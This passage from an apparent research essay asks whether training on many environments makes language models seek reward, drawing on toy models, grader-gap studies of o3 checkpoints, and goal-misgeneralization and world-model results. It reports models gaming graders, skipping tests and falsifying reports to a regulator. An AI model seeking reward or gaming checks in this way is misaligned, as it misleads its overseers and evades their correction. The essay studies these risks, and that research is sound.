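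At the start, the model hardly ever reasons about reward, so local skill gets almost all the practice. If local skill catches up before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking stops spreading. Reward-seeking can win in a single environment if it starts with an advantage and local skill improves slowly, or if it starts with no advantage but improves very fast.

Adding environments can change how fast a model learns to seek reward relative to how fast it learns local skills. Suppose there are $N$ identical environments, and a change in reward-seeking in one carries over to each of the others with strength $c>0$. The effective learnability of reward-seeking is then $a_p[1+(N-1)c]$. If local skills don't transfer, their learnability stays at $a_\ell$, so with enough environments the model learns reward-seeking faster.

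The number needed depends on how rare reward-seeking is at first. In the table, reward-seeking attempts always earn 0.8, other attempts earn 0.2 at first, and the learnabilities $a_p$ and $a_\ell$ are equal. Reward-seeking counts as winning if it makes up half of all attempts before local skill reaches 0.8.

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed, $c=0.5$ | Environments needed, $c=0.1$ |
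|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5 | about 18 |
| 1% | about 50 | about 250 |
| 0.1% | about 510 | about 2,600 |
| 0.01% | about 5,100 | about 26,000 |

If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relation in its full model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

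The pattern also holds in simulations where the environments differ from each other. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, transfer between environments weakens with distance, and starting skills and learnabilities vary at random. The slope of the boundary was similar for three ways of scattering the points. The simulations can't be used to estimate how many environments a real training run would need, because the distances were rescaled to make the three cases comparable.

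### What if local skills transfer too?

The table depends heavily on its assumption that local skills stay local. If they carry over with strength $d$, more environments help them as well, and the advantage of reward-seeking in learning speed becomes

$$\frac{1+(N-1)c}{1+(N-1)d},$$

which never exceeds $c/d$. Take $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.01$, so that local skills transfer only a fiftieth as well. The advantage then stays below 50 however many environments there are. A model that starts with 1% reward-seeking needs an advantage of about 26, which now takes some 110 environments instead of 50. A model that starts with 0.1% needs about 257 and never gets there. If both transfer equally well, adding identical environments speeds everything up and has no effect on the winner.

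Much of what a language model learns in one environment is useful in others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave arithmetic as an example of something that generalizes well but isn't reward-seeking. The model in *Physics of RL* has only two categories, so arithmetic counts as local skill unless the attempt also involves reasoning about reward. It is therefore safer to predict that training on more environments favours whatever transfers than to predict that it favours reward-seeking in particular.

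The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve attempts that involve thinking about it. *Physics of RL* calls this probably quite unrealistic and suggests a version in which local learning does help, which would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The model further assumes that transfer from different environments adds up and that training covers all the environments in parallel. Using a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments instead apparently led to similar conclusions.

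Another commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for each skill. Reward-seeking could then win because one general skill takes fewer resources to maintain than many local ones. This resembles the argument about limited memory in the debate over wrapper minds. But if reward-seeking works only when the local skill is already present, it uses extra resources, and training would do better to improve the local skill further. A third commenter pointed out that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. That would raise the learnability of local skill, and therefore the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to win.

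In these equations, local skill never declines, even when reward-seeking becomes dominant, because the right-hand side of the local-skill equation is never negative. The model just uses the skill less. If later training suppressed the reasoning about reward, the model could fall back on its local skills at whatever level they had reached. The simulations also define the critical number of environments by the *average* rate of reward-seeking, which can be high while local heuristics still determine the model's behaviour in some environments.

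*Physics of RL* proposes testing this on small language models. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward helps, and train a model to reason that way some of the time. They would then run reinforcement learning on one environment at a time and on sets of several, and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting rate when the set is larger.

### Motives that earn the same reward

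In the race above, reward-seeking starts with higher rewards. A broad motive and a local one may also earn exactly the same, as "please the user" and "write short functions" might on an easy coding task. The research group Geodesic analysed this situation for a single task. In its model, training changes the log-weight $\theta_i$ of each strategy at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

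where $\pi_i$ is how often the model uses the strategy, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Two strategies with the same reward have the same second factor, so the more common one gets the larger update. Its lead therefore grows throughout training.

Suppose that at first a model fails on 97% of attempts, succeeds through one motive on 2%, and succeeds through another on 1%. By the equation above, when the model succeeds on 80% of attempts, the first motive accounts for 73.3% of attempts and the second for 6.7%. When it succeeds on 99.8%, the shares are 98.9% and 0.9%. The second motive ends up about as common as it was at the start, even though training rewarded it every time. If the first motive is the local one, training on this task makes the model more local.

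Geodesic leaves training on several tasks to future work, but transfer between tasks is easy to add. If the broad motive's updates carry over between $N$ identical tasks with strength $c$ and the local motives' updates don't, the broad motive wins when $1+(N-1)c$ is greater than the ratio of a local motive's starting probability to the broad motive's. If $c=0.1$ and each local motive starts out ten times as probable as the broad one, the broad motive needs more than 91 tasks to win. So training on many tasks can favour a general motive that earns no more reward than the local ones, again provided that the local ones hardly transfer.

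Eliminating a local motive is harder than making a general motive stronger than it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that have no effect on reward but tend to occur together with something that does. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, and replaces reproductive success with reward. In a toy experiment, reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became less common. A trait that no action showed could not change.

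A local motive that raises reward in one environment and makes no difference in 99 others still has a small positive average covariance with reward, so training on all 100 strengthens it slightly. The 99 environments dilute the pressure in its favour but don't oppose it. Training weakens the motive only in environments where it appears and lowers reward, which is step 3 of the invariance argument. Brown and Young's agents kept their preference for blue diamonds for much the same reason.

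### Breadth at a fixed amount of training

Adding environments usually also means more training. To isolate the effect of having more environments, an experiment has to hold the total amount of training constant, so each environment gets a smaller share.

In the model from *Physics of RL*, with 500 identical environments and $c=0.5$, each local skill improves at 1/500 of the speed it would have if its environment were the only one. The tendency to seek reward still responds at about half of its single-environment speed, because every environment updates it. Adding environments therefore favours reward-seeking only because it slows the local skills more. A short training run over many environments could end before either has developed much.

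Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that could help to test such arguments. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it empirically across different training pipelines and models. One way to test whether training on more environments favours reward-seeking would be to compare these pressures in equally long runs with few and many environments.

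One study has isolated the effect of breadth in language-model training, but it measured success at tasks, not motives. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between "worlds", such as different code repositories, apps or websites, and structural variants of the same world. It compared training on 64 variants of one world with training on eight variants of each of eight worlds, keeping the number of environments, the compute and the training signal fixed. In software engineering, the success rate in worlds outside the training set was 18.0% after training on one world and 26.1% after training on eight. Training on more worlds also helped with user interfaces and tools, and on the web, where the study compared one world with four. Varying only the content, and not the structure, had very little effect.

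These results make it likely that varied training teaches more transferable skills. They don't show whether the models lost what they had learned about individual repositories. A programmer who has worked on eight projects may be better prepared for a ninth and still remember the quirks of the first. The results also suggest a complication for the toy models, in which the strength of transfer is fixed. If skills become more transferable as training gets broader, it matters less that local skills get little training, because general task skills can replace them without any change in motive.

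### Do models side more with the grader as training goes on?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured a general motive directly. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reading the model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this, because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. Describing the grader in a prompt is also unreliable, because the model may distrust the description. They therefore changed the beliefs by training two copies of a model further on invented articles, papers and textbooks, with each copy's documents making opposite claims about what the grader rewards.

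In one test, the first copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions rather than loops, minus the second copy's. If the rates were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and write comprehensions for their sake.

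Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints, versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run. The run trained the model for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the grader conflicted with the user, the developer or a fictional EU regulation. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed less, so the change was specific to the grader and didn't reflect a general willingness to follow authorities.

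It also affected honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using that tool. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave the same result.

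The measure appears to work as intended. Højmark and colleagues had trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap for the authority it had been trained to favour. Redwood Research had separately trained two models to exploit flaws in grading. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, had learned to exploit flaws less strongly, and its gap changed far less.

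None of this separates the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more training. A late checkpoint has had more training than an early one, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare runs of equal length with different numbers of environments. More training alone could produce the trend. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a single task succeed 80% of the time, while a way of cheating always gets full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to do the task honestly. With further training it moves to cheating, because that still earns a little more. Later checkpoints of this run would show a growing tendency to exploit the reward, even with only one task in training.

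To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few environments and some on many, and then measure the grader gap in each. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* shows that the training part of this design is practical.

The trend may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in their starting points and training, so breadth of training is only one of many possible reasons for the failure to replicate. Still, Olmo would be a good candidate for the missing experiment because its training is thoroughly documented.

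### Teaching good behaviour in many domains

A general motive can also be one that developers want. In *Reinforcement Learning towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that call for traits such as honesty, fairness, concern for human welfare and openness to correction. The conversations covered fields including health, education, science, law and engineering, and put the traits under pressure, for example from competing incentives. The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour than a model given the same amount of compute but not this training.

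So reinforcement learning can strengthen good behaviour well outside the situations it covers, as the argument for breadth requires. But the comparison is between training with and without these conversations, not between one domain and many. A model trained on the same traits in health alone might have done nearly as well. A model could also score better on most tests and still keep local habits, since a habit that appears in one kind of task has little effect on results across 50 tests.

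Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried the same thing with open models and their own data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or about 51,000 attempts in total. The model improved in domains outside its training and on broader alignment tests. It also held up better when prompts told it to adopt a harmful persona. Results were much weaker with two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models and that newer models had less room to improve. Whether a trait spreads seems to depend a good deal on the model and the data, as expected from the toy models if transfer or starting probabilities differ between models.

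### A general motive can produce local behaviour

A model's motives are hard to count from its behaviour in each environment. Højmark and colleagues describe a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray metadata about a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Without the metadata, the same motive would presumably lead it to give an odd number. Its behaviour would then depend on a contextual cue, as it would under a conditional rule, even though one motive can account for both answers.

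A model may also exploit flawed tests in many coding tasks through a narrow habit, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. Højmark and colleagues use this example to distinguish exploiting a reward from seeking it. Broad success at getting reward is therefore not enough to show that a general motive has replaced local ones.

When researchers have looked inside models for reasoning about graders, they seem to have found it only some of the time. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 says that a monitor reading the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes a model that increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, which could affect its behaviour. Neither result measures motives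 directly. But a model that checks whether its environment is exploitable can score highly in both kinds of environment while behaving badly only in the exploitable ones.

This makes such a motive difficult to train away. A model that follows the intended goal and a model that follows the grader can behave identically whenever they are graded. Højmark and colleagues, citing earlier work by Denison, MacDiarmid and others, warn that training against misbehaviour may therefore change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its preferences. For instance, if the safety training consists mainly of ordinary conversations, a model could learn that graders punish misconduct in conversations and draw no conclusion about long tasks with software tools. Adding such tasks to the safety training would fix that case, but it would help with other kinds of task only if the model didn't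 learn to tell those apart as well.

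## Do results about classifiers carry over to what an agent pursues?

Much of the evidence that ordinary training keeps environment-specific cues comes from classifiers, but the invariance argument is about goals. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows has made a mistake about what identifies a cow. An agent that runs to the right-hand end of every CoinRun level may have made a similar mistake about where coins are, or it may not be pursuing coins at all. Agents and classifiers also differ in what information they need and where their training data come from. Some of these differences suggest that environment-specific goals are easier to remove than environment-specific cues, and others suggest the opposite.

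### Using a cue and wanting it

Two agents could both always run right in training for different reasons. One pursues coins and has learned that they are usually on the right, so it uses direction as evidence of where to find them. The other pursues the right-hand end itself. The two agents behave identically as long as every coin is at the right-hand end.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that can distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that wants to reach the right-hand end. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for it as the one it chose. People who water their plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Once it is sure of the coin, an agent that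 wants coins has no reason to keep running right, but an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end still does.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to two CoinRun agents from earlier experiments. The first was trained only with the coin at the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The second was trained with coins in many positions. It stopped heading for the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

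The test can mislead in both directions. An agent might ignore a coin because it fails to recognize one in an unusual place. It might also react to what the intervention reveals rather than to the outcome being secure. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but more likely the extra sentence made the danger obvious. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's own reasons if the agent acts optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. These conditions are demanding for a trained network.

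Evidence about the first CoinRun agent also comes from inside its network, which has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. This suggests that the agent was not using the wall as evidence of a coin. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The description "wants to reach the wall" therefore fits the critic but not the actor.

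This distinction doesn't apply to a classifier, because its output doesn't bring anything about. The animal is a cow whatever label the classifier gives it, so there is no outcome for an experimenter to secure. *Goal Misgeneralization* avoids the problem with a broader definition that applies to any learner and doesn't require an internal goal. Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes if it has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour in a new setting fits a different goal. This makes the analogy with classifiers easier to defend, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end from one that wants coins and believes, despite the evidence, that they are always there.

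Defenders of the invariance argument can discount much of the classifier evidence by distinguishing the cues an agent uses from the goals it pursues. An agent can use an environment-specific cue as evidence without having an environment-specific goal, and better information can correct its reliance on the cue. But as Ngo and colleagues point out, if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

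### What a capable agent has to know

A capable agent may be unable to rely on crude cues, even as evidence. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

They represent the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility $U$ depends on the decision and the state of the world. A shift $\sigma$ changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as moving an object ten steps to the left, or applies a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Suppose its policy $\pi_\sigma$ comes within $\delta$ of the best possible expected utility under every shift:

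$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

Then, for almost all such networks, an observer can use the agent's policies to reconstruct an approximate model of everything that causally influences $U$. The reconstruction is exact if $\delta$ is zero, and for small $\delta$ its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

The proof works by mixing shifts in different proportions and finding the point where the best decision changes. In Colored MNIST, for example, the best pooled rule switches from colour to shape when reversed images make up 2/15 of the data. An observer could calculate from that number alone that following colour, compared with following shape, loses 6.5 times as much accuracy on a reversed image as it gains on an ordinary one. With enough of these switching points, the observer can determine the whole network.

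The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. If an agent achieves every goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, its policy determines the probability $P$ of any transition between states to within

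$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error is at most about 0.11 for a transition that happens half the time, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$. This bound does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, because they can act optimally without learning the transition probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives related results from an agent's average performance across a family of prediction tasks. The guarantees still depend on the agent's competence. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent is not competent, an observer can construct a wrong model of the world that fits the agent's policy as well as the correct model does.

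These results don't determine the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given and don't consider changes to it. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. Richens and colleagues need both the policy and the goal to recover the world model. An agent that wants coins and one that wants to reach the right-hand end of the level could therefore share a perfect model of CoinRun.

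The theorem also can't explain how an agent comes to have the intended goal, because it assumes the success that the invariance argument is supposed to explain. Moving a coin is one of the shifts the theorem covers, so an agent that meets its conditions for the goal of getting coins already goes for them wherever they are.

Still, it gives defenders of that argument a reasonable reply to the classifier evidence. A system that does well under many shifts cannot generally mistake grass for cows, so classifiers that make this mistake may be a poor guide to such a system. Critics can answer that an agent needs the same knowledge to follow a conditional rule or to behave well only during training.

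*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that does well across environments must keep some knowledge of local differences. Suppose every good policy leads to the same fork, where some environments require a left turn and others a right turn. The fork always looks the same, but a sign near the start shows which way to go. An agent that does well in both kinds of environment must remember something about the sign when it reaches the fork. If a wrong turn reduces reward by 1 unit and the agent falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.1 in each environment, the distributions of its memory states at the fork in the two kinds of environment must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

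A network can therefore need to retain environment-specific information to succeed in varied environments, in which case successful training cannot erase it. But Yamin and colleagues assume that the same outcomes are rewarded in every environment, so even an agent with a single fixed goal needs this information, and finding it in a network is not evidence of a local goal.

### Many environments or one repeated many times

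Benchmarks such as DomainBed use a handful of environments, while large training runs use many. The difference matters only if the added environments contradict the cue. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so an agent trains on a wide range of layouts. But when the coin is always at the end, every new level also rewards running right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels made more difference than the variety of layouts.

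The best argument for using more training environments is that at least one is then more likely to contradict a given proxy. Suppose each environment independently has a 2% chance of doing so. With three environments, the chance that none does is 94%. With a thousand, it is about two in a billion. On this view, benchmark results overstate how persistent local goals would be after large-scale training.

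But environments are rarely independent. If the same program grades a thousand tasks, a proxy for its approval may match that approval in all of them. Adding environments of the same kind doesn't increase the share of training where the two conflict. With random sampling, a share of 2% was too small in two of the three mouse games.

An environment can also contradict one proxy while reinforcing another. Moving the coin away from the wall, for example, separates the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall, but not from the goal of reaching something of the coin's colour. To predict which goals will survive training, one would need to know which pairs of possible goals the environments separate, and this can't be inferred from the number of environments.

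### Habits that keep exceptions out of the data

A classifier's predictions usually don't affect which photographs it trains on next. If 5% of the cow photographs show cows on sand, those photographs keep appearing however badly the classifier does on them. But an agent's actions determine much of what it learns from, so once it has a habit, it may stop meeting the cases that would correct the habit.

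*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a related problem, *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own behaviour creates the misleading correlation. In one of the paper's mazes, a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals will be rewarded. An agent that learns to go up after one signal and down after the other no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can tell from its position which one it saw. Position predicts the right goal only because the agent always takes the same route after each signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one route to the other, the agent could no longer choose the right goal.

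They trained agents in this maze and two others with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience. Performance in the altered mazes at first improved along with performance in training, but then fell as the agents settled into fixed routes. The agents had been learning behaviour that worked away from the usual route, and further training replaced it with a habit specific to that route. This is nearly the reverse of the invariance argument's prediction. Step 4 of the argument, in which training weakens whatever reduces reward, did not apply because the habit did not reduce reward in training.

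*Explore-Go* (2024) explains that once an agent training on a single task acts optimally on its usual route, it earns no extra reward by learning what to do elsewhere. This also affects step 3, which requires training to include conflicts, because a level may contain a conflict that the agent never encounters. Suppose an agent with four possible moves picks one at random 10% of the time and otherwise follows its habit. If it can discover a better goal only by making three particular moves that it never makes by habit, it will do so in about one of every 64,000 attempts.

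Some training methods reduce the problem. Suau and colleagues also tested DQN, which stores past experiences and learns from them repeatedly. It still performed optimally in the altered mazes long after settling on a route. In the maze with the signal, it got worse when they cut its memory from 100,000 stored experiences to 10,000, but taking random actions 10% of the time prevented this. PPO agents also kept their performance in that maze when 20% of their chosen actions were replaced with random ones. In another maze, however, random noise wasn't enough. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) similarly proposes exploring more during training, so that agents learn to act well from more states.

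Defenders of the invariance argument can therefore reply that self-selected data is a problem of poor exploration, which developers can fix, and that a curriculum that selects environments where the agent has high regret steers training towards its failures. But exploration can be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Suau and colleagues used deliberately simple mazes and did not measure how common the problem is in realistic training, though *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several earlier studies that report evidence of it. These habits mostly concern what an agent treats as evidence, not what it pursues. Even so, where an agent can avoid the situations that would contradict its habits, classifier results are likely to make local habits look easier to correct than they are.

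### Cues that every training environment shares

Training on varied environments can't make an agent discard a cue that has the same relation to reward in all of them. In one maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. Position was therefore useless as a cue, but the target was always both yellow and a line. When the experimenters offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of the cases where it didn't get stuck or have to pass through the line. Training had not determined this preference, and Brown and Young's agents, also trained in small mazes, usually gave more weight to shape than to colour.

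Results about classifiers carry over best to agents when the problem is missing information, because that affects any learner. Richens and Everitt point out that even if training rewards an agent for learning a causal model, the agent can't learn one that its data don't identify.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that observers face the same limit. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the result. Two different internal models both imply that the first treatment succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%, and they agree on how often each result occurs with each level of blood pressure. If another drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, the success rates become 80% and 20% under one model, but 40% and 80% under the other. An AI with the first model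 would keep choosing the first treatment, while an AI with the second would switch, and their earlier behaviour would not show which model either had. Both want patients to recover, so knowing an agent's goal with certainty may not be enough to predict what it will do.

The best defense of the invariance argument is that a cue shared by many varied environments will probably be reliable in most new ones too. Developers who suspect a particular proxy can also add environments that contradict it, and a pretrained model may already have learned from other data to distinguish yellow things from lines. But the environments share some features because they are all used for training. If every episode ends with a grade, for example, developers can't tell from any episode whether the agent would pursue the same goal without one.
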